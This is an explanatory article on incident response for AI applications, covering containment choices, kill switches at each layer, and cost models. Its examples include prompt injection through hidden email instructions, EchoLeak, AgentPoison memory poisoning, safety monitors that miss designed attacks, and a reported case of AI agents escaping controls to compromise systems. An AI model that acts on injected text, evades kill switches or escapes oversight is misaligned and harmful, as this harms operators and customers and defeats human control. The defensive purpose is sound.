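# Containment playbooks for AI failures: choosing the first action in an incident

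## What containment means for an AI system

Containment is the stage of incident response in which a team limits the harm from an incident before anyone has removed the cause. A company that finds an intruder on a laptop, for example, takes the laptop off the network first and then works out how the intruder got in. Companies that run AI systems follow the same order, though the systems are less familiar. If a chatbot starts quoting a refund policy that does not exist, or an assistant with access to a mailbox starts forwarding what it finds there, someone has to choose what to switch off before the reason is known. Many organisations record that choice beforehand in a playbook, a procedure that sets out who does what, and in which order, for one kind of incident. A team's default move is the containment action it takes first unless it has a stated reason not to.

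### Containment in the response cycle

Incident response has six stages: preparation, detection, containment, removal of the cause (which security staff call eradication), recovery and review. A standard reference is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 edition drew the cycle as a loop of four phases, with containment, eradication and recovery combined in one. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is Revision 3, announced on 3 April 2025 (NIST, 2025). It replaces the loop with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and run all the time. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, and containment falls under Respond. Review is no longer a separate phase. Teams now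 feed lessons back as they find them, because recovery often takes weeks or months, whereas incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and usually over in a day or two.

Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing the expansion of an incident, but the line between containment and eradication is not always clear. They list disabling breached accounts under eradication, yet a team that disables an account in the first ten minutes to stop an intruder from using it is plainly containing the incident. For a playbook, whether a step counts as containment depends on its purpose and timing.

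Revision 3 gives little help in choosing a containment step. It omits detailed instructions because these change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a static document. It does suggest basing the choice on the type of incident, the value of what the incident threatens, and how long the measure has to last. An emergency workaround may have to be removed within hours, a temporary one may stay for two weeks, and some measures are permanent.

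NIST's draft guidance is divided on whether AI changes any of this. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) give separate advice on securing AI systems and on using AI for defence. For securing AI systems, they say that containment is more important because incidents started by an AI can move faster than people can, but that the methods "remain the same". For using AI in defence, in the same table row, they call for AI-specific steps, such as quickly removing a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges. NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft, which it has renamed the *Cyber SI Profile*, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence".

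Containment works the same way for the parts that an AI system shares with other software. A team cancels a leaked key in the same way no matter who or what leaked it. The similarity is weaker for parts with no older counterpart, such as a memory that an assistant fills from its own conversations. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS, matches containment to the system's design. It calls for resetting the memory if the system has one, quarantining the data source if the system retrieves documents, and disabling the tools if the system can act.

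### The parts of an AI application and their controls

For example, a shop might run a support assistant that reads customer email, searches the shop's internal documents and issues refunds. The assistant's requests pass through a model gateway, a service that routes requests from applications to models and enforces limits, versions and access rules. The gateway sends the requests to a model from vendor A, and the shop keeps vendor B as a backup.

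Suppose a customer emails about a parcel that never came. The application combines the shop's standing instructions, the email, any refund policy passages the search found, any stored information about the customer, and a list of available actions into one text. The gateway passes this text to vendor A's model, which returns more text. The application treats the output either as a reply to the customer or as a request to act, such as looking up order A173. If the output is a request, the application carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

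The model in this loop only produces text. The application issues refunds because it treats some of that text as an instruction and has a key to the refund system. A team can therefore contain most of what the assistant does without changing the model, and each part of the application offers its own control.

| Part | Its job in the shop | The control it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the assembled text into a reply or a request to act | Rollback: return to an earlier version known to have worked |
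| System prompt | Carries the shop's standing instructions with each request | Prompt rotation: replace an exposed or altered prompt, and any secret it contained |
| Retrieved documents | Supply the refund policy and other internal text | Quarantine: take a suspect document or source out of the search |
| Memory | Brings facts from earlier conversations into later ones | Reset: clear the stored entries, or keep them out of new sessions |
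| Connectors | Link the assistant to email, documents and refunds | Disabling: switch off one link, or allow it to read but not act |
| Credentials | Let the connectors into those systems | Revocation: make a key, token or session invalid for everyone |
| Gateway | Stands between the application and the models | Rate limit: cap requests or tokens in a given time; also blocks and fixed model versions |
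| Vendor | Runs the model | Failover: send the work to vendor B |

A kill switch is any control outside the model that immediately disables a whole system, an agent or a single capability. It can belong to more than one of these rows, since the shop could build one into the gateway or the refund connector.

*Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads*, from the response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides the application differently. It counts guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs) and training data among the parts, and lists seven things for investigators to check, including access and agency, which is the application's power to change other resources. Agency strongly influences the blast radius, meaning the users, data, systems and business functions that an incident can affect. In the team's example, an application has full access to an email service that it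 does not need, so an intruder could send spam through it by prompting the model. The logs on the receiving side then show the AI service as the source of the request. A responder who blocks that source blocks the assistant for everybody and may still not know which user was responsible.

### Why responders cannot rely on replaying a fault

To understand a fault in ordinary software, an engineer runs the same input again and watches what happens. An AI application may behave differently the second time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the reasons for this difference by layer, using a support agent that handles refund disputes as its running example.

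The first layer is the choice of each word. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when high and concentrates them on the top score when low. The software then usually draws a token at random using these probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the agent can look up the order (with a score of 2.5), escalate to a person (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, it looks up the order 64% of the time and denies the request about 2%.

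Suppose the denial was the incident. On these numbers, even with the fault fully present, ten replays would all come out clean about 82% of the time, and a responder would need about 36 replays for an even chance of seeing the fault at least once. A few clean replays are therefore very weak evidence that the danger has passed.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists lowering the temperature among its containment steps for simple systems. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the denials to about 0.1%, but it also raises the probability of the top-scoring action from 64% to 87%. If an attacker's text has made the harmful action the top-scoring one, a lower temperature makes the harm happen more often.

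Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token, outputs can differ. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Whoever runs the hardware can fix this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical outputs from the model Qwen3-8B in 1,000 repeated runs, though throughput fell by about 61.5% in its baseline version. The shop rents its model, so it can't do this. Its vendor may also put a new version behind the same model name without telling anyone, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists as one source of changed outputs.

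Despite some variation from the hardware, a single model call seems to repeat fairly well when the input text is identical and the random seed is fixed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of completions collected from OpenAI's API with a fixed seed, outputs diverged only rarely, at a small number of token positions.

The bigger obstacle in an incident is that the assistant seldom receives the same text twice. By the time a responder tries the email again, the order record has changed, the assistant has stored something new about the customer, and a colleague may have edited the policy document. If the refund connector is still live, the replay could also issue a second refund. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the assembled text and replaying recorded tool results instead of calling live tools. This works only if someone kept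 the records, and AWS warns that Amazon Bedrock does not log prompts and responses by default.

Replay is therefore mainly a tool for the investigation, after the harm has stopped. The team has to choose its first action based on what it can see the system doing.

### Five failure classes

A failure class is a group of incidents that call for the same first action. Five cover most of what can go wrong with an assistant like the shop's:

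- Prompt injection: text from a user, an email, a document or a web page makes the system act against its operator's instructions.
- Data leak: the system gives information to someone who has no right to it.
- Model misbehaviour: the system produces wrong or harmful output, or takes wrong actions, with no attacker needed.
- Resource exhaustion: the system uses up computing capacity, quota or money faster than its operator can allow.
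- Vendor compromise: an outside supplier of the model, or of another component, is no longer safe to trust.

Not all of these count as incidents under the older rules. NIST's definition requires a threat to information or information systems, or a breach of law or policy, and Revision 3 covers only cybersecurity events. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), written for security staff by the software-security foundation OWASP, includes any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended, harmful or risk-raising results. Its example is the Air Canada chatbot that invented a bereavement-fare policy. There was no attack, but a Canadian tribunal still ordered the airline to compensate the customer. An organisation that uses the narrower definition could leave such a chatbot running while staff argue over who should handle it.

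Most published lists sort incidents by where the problem arises. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI's category of deployment incidents includes both prompt injection and an agent that closes the curtains because its user said "thanks". Sorting this way helps an engineer who is looking for the flaw, but the two incidents need different responses, since only the prompt injection calls for cutting off hostile text. Grouping incidents by the response they need, as one academic framework also does, helps the person who has to act first.

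The five classes still overlap, because they mix causes with effects. Prompt injection and vendor compromise are causes, while data leaks, misbehaviour and exhaustion are effects that a team observes. An incident involving MathGPT, a prototype that solved mathematics problems by having a model write and run code, fell into three classes. OWASP recounts that researchers used an injected prompt to make it print the secret variables of its host system, including an API key, and that the same route could have exhausted its resources. Blocking the injected prompt would have left the key usable by anyone who had copied it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, fell into two classes, because a crafted email could make the assistant send out confidential data without a click from the user. Microsoft patched it before any customer was harmed.

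A team usually notices the effect of an incident before its cause. Suppose an email to the shop contains a hidden instruction telling the AI system to repeatedly search internal documents for supplier prices and send them back. The first alarm may well be an unusually high bill. If a responder classifies the incident as resource exhaustion and sets a rate limit, that is the right response for that class, but it only slows the leak of supplier prices.

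## Whether to stop the whole system or only the affected part

A rate limit was too narrow for the shop whose assistant was sending out supplier prices. Switching the assistant off would have stopped the leak whatever its cause, but it would also have left customers with late parcels without an answer. Published guidance differs on this choice. Microsoft advises restricting an AI system as soon as harm appears and investigating while the restrictions are in place. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, more strongly emphasizes isolating the faulty part and keeping the rest in service.

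### The case for restricting first

*Incident response for AI: Same fire, different fuel*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, argues that a gap in a safety classifier (a program that screens text for harmful content) can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. The cause may be a mixture of training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's own text, so an investigation can narrow the possibilities without ever finding a single defect. A team that waits to find the cause before acting may therefore wait a very long time.

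The effect of speed is easy to work out. If a system produces *r* harmful outputs a minute, the number that get out before a stop takes effect is

$$N = r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

where the three times are how long the team takes to notice the problem, to decide what to do and to do it. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 40 emails a minute and, after a bad edit to a policy document, one reply in ten promises a refund that the shop does not owe. That is four false promises a minute. If staff need 30 minutes to notice, 45 to agree on the cause and 5 to act, 320 customers receive a false promise. If they skip the discussion of the cause, 140 do. A clerk who had misread the same document and answered ten emails an hour would have made one or two false promises in the full 80 minutes, so with a human at the keyboard the discussion would have cost almost nothing.

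Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the response into three stages:

- In the first hour, the team blocks inputs that it knows to be harmful, turns on content filters and restricts access.
- In the first 24 hours, it extends those measures to related variants, using automated pattern analysis because there may be thousands of items to check.
- Over the following days or weeks, it fixes the source of the problem by updating classifiers, adjusting the model or changing the wider system.

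To deal with the hidden instruction, the shop might block the sender in the first hour and search the mailbox for similar emails over the next day. Later it could rebuild the assistant so that customer email cannot trigger searches of supplier files. Microsoft considers blocklists a stopgap because attackers adapt to them, and it wants a watch period after every stage. It also concedes that teams with immature incident management may lack the discipline to follow through on the stages.

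Under the same guidance, a team should have at least one containment action that it can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause. This is a useful test of readiness because anyone can run it as a timed drill. It is also lenient, because the 60 minutes start only when someone declares an incident. The shop could pass and still send 240 false promises after the declaration, in addition to those it sent before. For a system that acts quickly, it is better to treat an hour as the maximum and aim to act sooner.

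OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for its own research. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) recounts that the company overhauled its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Without such a rule, staff who are unsure usually keep discussing the problem while the system runs.

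The rule covers training and testing, where a pause mainly delays OpenAI's own work, so it is weaker evidence for how to treat a system that customers are using. Actual stops can also take much longer than an hour. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes one that took two and a half hours.

Microsoft adds that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. This is convincing for raising an alarm, which takes up a few people's time, but not for shutting a system down. A false alarm that closes the shop's main support channel in the week before Christmas is expensive, and staff who have been through one may hesitate the next time.

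### How kill switches work at each layer

An operator can restrict an AI system quickly only if there is something to switch off. Scribner points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so no single switch can stop it. A company that rents a model has an easier task, because it controls the application around the model and can cut that application off at several points. For example, the Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

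The shop's widest switch covers the whole application. The gateway refuses every request from the assistant, and the website shows a contact form instead. Without new text from the model, the assistant starts no new actions, but actions the application has already queued may still go ahead. The switch also doesn't stop a forgotten copy of the assistant that calls vendor A directly with its own key.

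If the shop runs one agent for refunds and another for delivery questions, it can stop just the refund agent. This works only if each agent has its own identity and credentials, because revoking a shared key stops both. If one agent can pass work to another, the task may also continue there after the first agent stops.

Switching off a connector is narrower still. The shop could take "issue a refund" off the list of actions it sends to the model, but the model could still output a refund request, and a badly written application might carry it out. Having the refund system reject the connector's key is safer because it works even when the application is at fault. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the key capability is being able to revoke one connector in minutes without redeploying the application,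 since this makes the difference between precise containment and an outage.

In read-only mode, the shop replaces a connector's key with one that can look things up but change nothing. The assistant can still tell a customer where a parcel is, but it can no longer issue refunds. Read-only mode gives little protection against leaks, because an assistant that can read supplier prices and reply to emails can still put the prices in a reply.

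When human approval is required, the application holds each proposed action until a person accepts it. This keeps the service running and stops most harmful actions, if reviewers have time to check them. If the assistant proposes 300 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, the shop needs ten hours of staff time a day. Under that pressure, reviewers may start to approve everything. Human approval therefore works best for actions that are rare and serious, or for the first few hours of an incident.

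All of these switches are outside the model, and they have to be, so that they work no matter what the model writes. A line in the system prompt telling the model to stop issuing refunds would be less reliable, because it would reach the model in the same block of text as the customer's email, and everything in that block can affect the model's response. The model would usually follow the instruction, but an attacker who had already got it to ignore its operator's other instructions could get it to ignore this one too.

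The AI Safety Institute likewise calls for an isolated control interface that has higher privileges than the AI system and keeps working during an anomaly. The shop's assistant must therefore not have credentials that can change the gateway's settings, or an injected instruction could make it restore its own access. MuleSoft promises that its kill order stays in effect even if an agent tries to evade it. Scribner reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, but that problem is much harder than the shop's.

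The switch also needs a rule for its own failures. In a typical design, the application checks a shared setting before each step and continues only if allowed. If it cannot read the setting, it can either carry on ("fail open") or stop ("fail closed"). Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends failing closed, but then a fault in the shared setting halts every agent that depends on it. Such a halt is acceptable for an agent that issues refunds but harder to justify for one that only gives opening hours.

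Software can operate a switch faster than people can, but only if it detects the problem. Scribner cites a test in which Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them every time. Most real faults are less carefully hidden than these attacks, but a company that relies on automatic shutdown still needs a manual switch and a way for customers and staff to report what the monitoring has missed.

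### Tasks cut off halfway

A sudden stop can itself cause damage. Suppose the assistant handles a refund in three steps: it sends the money, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. If the switch stops it between the first and second steps, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded. When the shop turns the assistant back on, the assistant may send the money again.

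Hemingway tests both a hard stop, which ends the task wherever it is, and a graceful pause, which lets the agent reach a safe point and then holds it there until a person decides what happens next. In the refund example, a paused agent would finish all three steps for the current customer and take no new cases. However, a pause allows at least one more action and relies on the agent's software working properly. If the agent is emailing confidential files, the next action would itself cause harm, so only a hard stop will do. If it is issuing slightly wrong refunds, letting one more go through is less trouble than sorting out a half-finished one.

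Some preparation makes hard stops safer. The shop can give each refund a unique number and have the payment system reject any number it has already received, so that a repeated request does not pay twice. It can also have the application record each action before attempting it, so that staff have a list of actions whose outcomes they need to check after a stop. Neither measure recalls money or messages that have already gone out, and revoking a key does not cancel a payment the bank has accepted.

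A stop also has to last. Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016. By 25 March the company had taken it offline, and its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for the bot's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious users, but on 30 March it put the bot back on Twitter by accident during a test. Tay posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*).

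Withdrawing the whole bot was the right first move. Tay only posted, so there was no unaffected part to keep running, and no business depended on it. The accident a few days later shows the need for a shutdown that ordinary testing cannot undo. In the shop, that could mean revoking the assistant's live credentials as well as turning it off, so that if a developer restarts it by mistake, it cannot reach any live systems.

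### The case for containing only the affected part

Few companies could withdraw a working system as easily as Microsoft withdrew Tay. Once an assistant handles most of a shop's customer email, stopping it harms customers too, and the staff who used to answer those emails may have moved to other jobs. The AI Safety Institute starts from this concern. It sees shutting down a whole system as a frequent result of poor preparation, and it sorts organisations into four quadrants by two abilities, observability and controllability. Observability is how far they can monitor, in real time, the basis for the system's decisions, its internal state and the flow of data. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour to suit the situation.

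The Institute calls it an unmanaged situation when an organisation can neither observe nor control its system. An organisation that can observe but not control has "limited control". For example, staff at the shop might see wrong refunds on a dashboard while the only person who can cancel the key is on holiday. An organisation that can control but not observe has "limited observation", which leads to excessive countermeasures. The shop would be able to switch off any connector but have no record of which documents the assistant had read, so it would switch off everything. Ideally, an organisation has both abilities and uses them to stop only what needs stopping.

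The Institute also warns that fixed responses can cause excessive downtime. It argues that AI systems update themselves and change during operation, so it is hard to decide in advance how much to halt. This is a fair description of the application around a rented model, where documents, stored memories, connectors and the vendor's model version all change. It is exaggerated for the model itself, which does not normally learn from customers' emails as it answers them. A January instruction to disable the email connector may be wrong by June if the warehouse has started using the same connector for delivery notices. The warning applies to any default action, including a narrow one, because a connector added in March will be missing from January's list of things to switch off.

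Older containment methods work on units with clear boundaries, such as a server, an account or a network segment. The AI Safety Institute argues that AI systems lack such boundaries, so responders may stop too much or too little. In its example, a document collection accidentally includes personal information, and an operator that cannot find and isolate the files may have to shut down the whole system to protect a few people's data. The remedy is to divide the system beforehand into smaller units that can be stopped separately. In a system that retrieves documents, these include each data source, search condition and outside service. In an agent, they include each connection to an outside service and the ability to write to memory.

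The Institute's longer-term proposal is an "AI as an Incident Judge", which would trace the cause of an incident and choose the smallest stop that is sufficient. Its evidence consists of invented scenarios. In one, an attacker hides an instruction in a call centre's FAQ list, and the assistant starts telling everyone that returns are free. Without good controls, the company is flooded with returns and suspends its use of AI. With them, the system detects the edit, switches to a backup list and keeps running. Because the Institute wrote both outcomes, the comparison explains the idea but doesn't show that it works. The judge would also need to find the cause within minutes, and the Institute lists finding causes among the main difficulties in responding to AI incidents.

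The Coalition for Secure AI matches containment steps to a system's design. Operators can establish the design long before anything goes wrong, so this approach can help them limit how much of the system they shut down without first finding the cause. The last column below gives examples of what each set of steps could miss.

| Type of system | The Coalition's containment steps | What the steps could miss |
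|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Check inputs, lower the temperature, filter content | Harmful text that the filter does not recognise |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | The same hostile text, if a user sends it again |
| Model with document retrieval | Quarantine the data source, check what the search returns | A copy of the bad text in another source |
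| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that each tool has only the access it needs | Harmful replies that involve no tool |
| Agent with document retrieval | Combine the steps above, with a focus on the interfaces between parts | Links between parts that nobody has mapped |

The list is most helpful for simple systems. The shop's assistant has memory, documents and tools, which puts it in the last row, where the guidance is least specific. Taking all the steps at once would remove the assistant's memory, policy documents and ability to act, leaving little of the service. To choose only some of the steps, the team would have to guess at the cause again.

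That guess can be wrong even when the system seems to behave well. The Coalition for Secure AI summarises research on AgentPoison, an attack that plants malicious records in an agent's memory or documents and retrieves them with a trigger phrase. In tests on three agents, the trigger retrieved the planted records at least 82% of the time, while performance on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%. If someone had attacked the shop this way, a responder who quarantined the wrong source and then tested the system with a few normal emails would see nothing wrong.

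Meghnagi and colleagues, who favour graduated containment, partly answer this by advising responders to ask what was reachable from the compromised session, as well as what the attacker did. That means listing the documents the assistant could retrieve, the tools it could call and the other systems that relied on its output. Stopping everything within reach affects more than stopping only what was visibly damaged, but less than stopping all of the company's use of AI. It requires an up-to-date map of permissions, which a team can't draw from scratch in the first ten minutes.

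### What the choice depends on

The two views overlap a good deal in practice. Microsoft's examples of early containment include disabling a feature, applying a filter and throttling access, all of which leave part of the system running. Meghnagi and colleagues accept that a full shutdown may be the safest choice, though a costly one. Both sides want responders to have switches ready and to practise using them before an incident.

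When the team cannot tell which component is at fault, someone who wants to restrict first will stop more than seems necessary and restore each part once it has been checked. Someone who wants to protect the service will stop only the part most likely to be at fault, and stop more if the harm continues. The first approach risks an unnecessary loss of service, while the second risks further harm. Which mistake is worse depends on three facts about the incident.

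One factor is how fast the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. Widening a stop in steps takes time, because the team has to wait after each step to see whether it worked. When harm is fast and permanent, there is rarely time for even one wrong guess about what to stop. With four false promises a minute and a 15-minute wait, each wrong guess allows 60 more false promises. The shop could correct those by writing to the customers, but it could not recall 60 emails containing other people's addresses.

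The choice also depends on how confident the team is about which parts of the system the harm passes through. For a wrong refund this is often clear, since all refunds go through one connector, and a narrow stop is reasonable even if the team does not know why the assistant is misbehaving. For a leak it may be less clear, because the assistant can disclose information in a chat reply, an email or a search request to an outside site. The team then has to close every route it knows of, and it should assume that there may be others.

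The last factor is the harm an outage would cause, which varies far more between companies than the technical facts do. An afternoon without the assistant is a nuisance for the shop if it has a contact form and staff who can answer it. But if a hospital uses a similar assistant to pass urgent messages to doctors, stopping it may be more dangerous than the fault. Preparation can reduce this harm, so a company that has rehearsed working without its assistant can stop it on weaker evidence.

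Companies also have reason to prepare for outages they do not choose. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several bills before the US Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which aims to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk catastrophic damage. Such a shutdown could disrupt everyday work at any business that rents the model. A business needs a fallback for that event, and the same fallback makes its own kill switch less disruptive to use.

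In the example of the shop's high bill, staff know at the first alarm only that the assistant is running far too many searches. They need to act quickly because it may be sending out something the shop can't get back. They can't be confident about the cause, because a high bill fits several. The shop also doesn't want to leave its customers without answers. These facts favor choosing what to stop based on what the assistant can do, since nobody yet knows what is wrong with it. The shop can block its outgoing messages, outside searches and refunds, keep a rate limit on to control the bill, and let it draft replies that staff check and send. That would contain a leak, a run of bad refunds or a hostile instruction, but customers would wait longer for answers. If the drafts pile up faster than staff can read them, the shop can switch the assistant off and put up the contact form.

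## How to weigh an outage against continuing harm, and who decides

Robert Saul, who runs the AWS team that helps customers through security incidents, offers a third view in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026). He warns that customers who improvise containment can do more harm than the attacker. The title slide is dated 14 May 2025, almost certainly a slip for 2026, since the slides carry a 2026 copyright and NIST lists Saul among the speakers at a workshop it held in May 2026.

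### Costing each action beforehand

Saul gives three examples of containment that backfires. Killing an agent can corrupt the systems that rely on it, as with the shop's half-finished refund. Rolling back a model can break services built around the newer version, perhaps because the old one writes order numbers in a format that the refund system rejects. Isolating a vector store, the index an assistant uses to find relevant documents, can take down a live service. Saul argues that in each case, nobody had worked out before the team had to act which business functions relied on the component.

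The slides contain no case histories or counts, so they don't establish how often this happens. Two failures in ordinary software show that it can happen. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, described an outage on 5 December 2025 that began when staff used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the written procedure, and the switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on that type of rule. A bug that had been in the code for years then made the network return errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The outage lasted 25 minutes. The change reached every server within about a minute, as an emergency switch should, but that left no time to notice the mistake on a few servers first.

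Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no procedure for incidents. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation made it send a flood of unintended orders, and it lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. SiliconANGLE (2013) reported that staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and that they removed the new code from seven servers. According to the SEC order quoted in jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, those seven had been processing orders correctly. Removing the code spread the fault to them. Knight's case supports Saul's advice to plan, but it gives no reason to avoid stopping a system completely, because halting all trading would almost certainly have cost far less.

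Saul's remedy is a decision tree for each AI component, which a team builds in six steps:

1. Map the components to the business functions they support, starting with those that bring in revenue or deal with customers. The shop might find that its warehouse also depends on the assistant's email connector.
2. List the containment options for each component, such as revoking a key, rolling back, isolating, disabling or switching to a fallback.
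3. Write down the knock-on effects in business terms. "Email connector off" becomes "parcels leave a day late".
4. Put the options in order for each type of incident, ranked by how much of the business is exposed. For wrong refunds, the shop might revoke the refund key first, then stop the refund agent, and stop the whole assistant last.
5. Decide who can approve each option, based on its effect on the business as well as on technical severity.
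6. Rehearse with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident, and include the machine-learning engineers and the business owners.

Saul also asks teams to estimate the harm from doing nothing. This is easy to overlook, and a decision tree that omits it makes stopping the system always look worse than leaving it running.

### A simple cost model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented figures for the shop, and is not part of Saul's advice. It adds up the cost of an incident from the moment the team chooses an action until someone fixes the cause:

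$$\text{Cost} = h\,t + h\,r\,(T-t) + c\,(T-t)$$

Here *h* is the harm per hour, *t* is the delay in hours before the action works, *r* is the share of the harm that remains afterwards, *c* is the hourly cost of the action, and *T* is the number of hours until the fix. The first term is the harm done before the action works, the second is the harm that still gets through, and the third is the cost of the lost service.

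Suppose the assistant is issuing wrong refunds and a fix will take eight hours. The shop can stop the whole assistant or disable only the refund connector, which takes longer because staff have to find the right key.

| | Full stop | Disabling one connector |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before it works (*t*) | 0.05 hours | 0.25 hours |
| Share of harm remaining (*r*) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cost per hour (*c*) | $5,000 | $500 |
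| Total if the harm is $2,000 an hour | $39,850 | $5,925 |
| Total if the harm is $50,000 an hour | $42,250 | $55,125 |

The two options cost the same when the harm is about $36,800 an hour. Below that, the shop should disable the connector.

This assumes that the team is right about the connector. If there is a 30% chance that the team is wrong and disabling the connector does nothing, the options cost the same when the harm is about $11,700 an hour. That much doubt lowers the level of harm that justifies a full stop by about two thirds.

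The break-even point also depends on how long a fix takes. With a one-hour fix instead of an eight-hour one, it is about $15,900 if the diagnosis is certain and $9,200 with the 30% doubt, because the connector's 15-minute delay is then a quarter of the incident. A team can therefore decide one hour at a time. It can stop everything for an hour, find out in that time whether the refunds go through the connector, and then restore the rest.

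Teams often have little idea how long a fix will take. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every system before it goes into use. Past outages of other services may be a poor guide to how long a fix will take, since *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that mitigation times for generative AI incidents at Microsoft differed markedly from those for other cloud services. At $5,000 an hour, a two-week stop would cost the shop about $1.7 million, so a plan that begins with a full stop needs a cheaper measure to follow it.

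The cost of an action also changes with the hour and season. *REACT* (2024), which deals with vehicle intrusions, notes that many cost models give each response a fixed cost even though the real cost varies. A team with no reliable figures can still rank its options with labels such as "low" and "high". *Survivor* (2019), a system for responding to intrusions on ordinary computers, uses such labels because its designers assumed that data for money estimates would be missing.

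The model's most serious omission is harm that money cannot repair, such as the disclosure of a customer's home address. It handles harm to people even less well, because once someone's safety is a dollar figure in *h*, an expensive enough outage can outweigh it. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a draft checklist for small teams, ranks people first, then irreversible loss of data, then money, then reputation. A team can apply that order before doing any arithmetic. It can rule out options that leave people in danger or let permanent harm continue, then compare the costs of the rest. The same test applies to stopping the system, since an outage can also hurt people.

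The model also leaves out any one-off damage the action causes, such as half-finished refunds or an outage like Cloudflare's. A team that knows of such a risk can add a fixed amount for it to that option's total.

### When the cause is unclear

The 30% example shows why responders should contain the visible effect first when nobody yet understands the incident. An action aimed at a suspected cause is useful only if the suspicion is correct. If *p* is the chance that the suspicion is wrong, this risk adds *p·h·(1 − r)* to the expected cost of every hour after the action. With harm of $10,000 an hour and the connector's figures, that is $2,700 an hour. The shop should therefore prefer an action that works whatever the cause, unless it costs over $2,700 an hour more.

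Suppose the assistant is promising refunds that the shop doesn't owe. Quarantining the policy document stops the promises only if the document is at fault. Holding every reply that mentions a refund until a person has read it works whether the cause is the document, a hidden instruction in an email, or a new version of vendor A's model.

Acting on the cause can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent handed out a schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and switched a desk lamp on and off. A separate agent ran other devices and never saw the schedule. In one version of the test, the alert identified the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started serving users. The results are averages over five runs.

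| Action after the alert | Bad lamp commands | Replies affected by the bad schedule | Good commands from the separate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Revoke only the assistant's access to the lamp | 0 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 10 |

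Rejecting the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, the same step prevented all the harm and kept all 45 replies correct. Blocking the effect worked at either time, and blocking it only for the assistant also spared the healthy agent. However, the researchers' system needs a record of what each agent has read to choose such a narrow block automatically, and few companies keep one. The test did not include an attacker who adapts to the controls.

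The rule can fail because the effect a team sees first may not be the worst one, as with the shop's high bill. The team should therefore also ask what else could cause the same signs, and block any route to permanent harm that it cannot rule out.

### Who may stop a system

Every minute spent looking for someone with the authority to act adds to the delay *t*. If the harm costs $40,000 an hour and the shop takes half an hour to reach a senior manager, the wait adds $17,500 to the cost of a full stop, after subtracting the cost of the half hour of outage it avoids.

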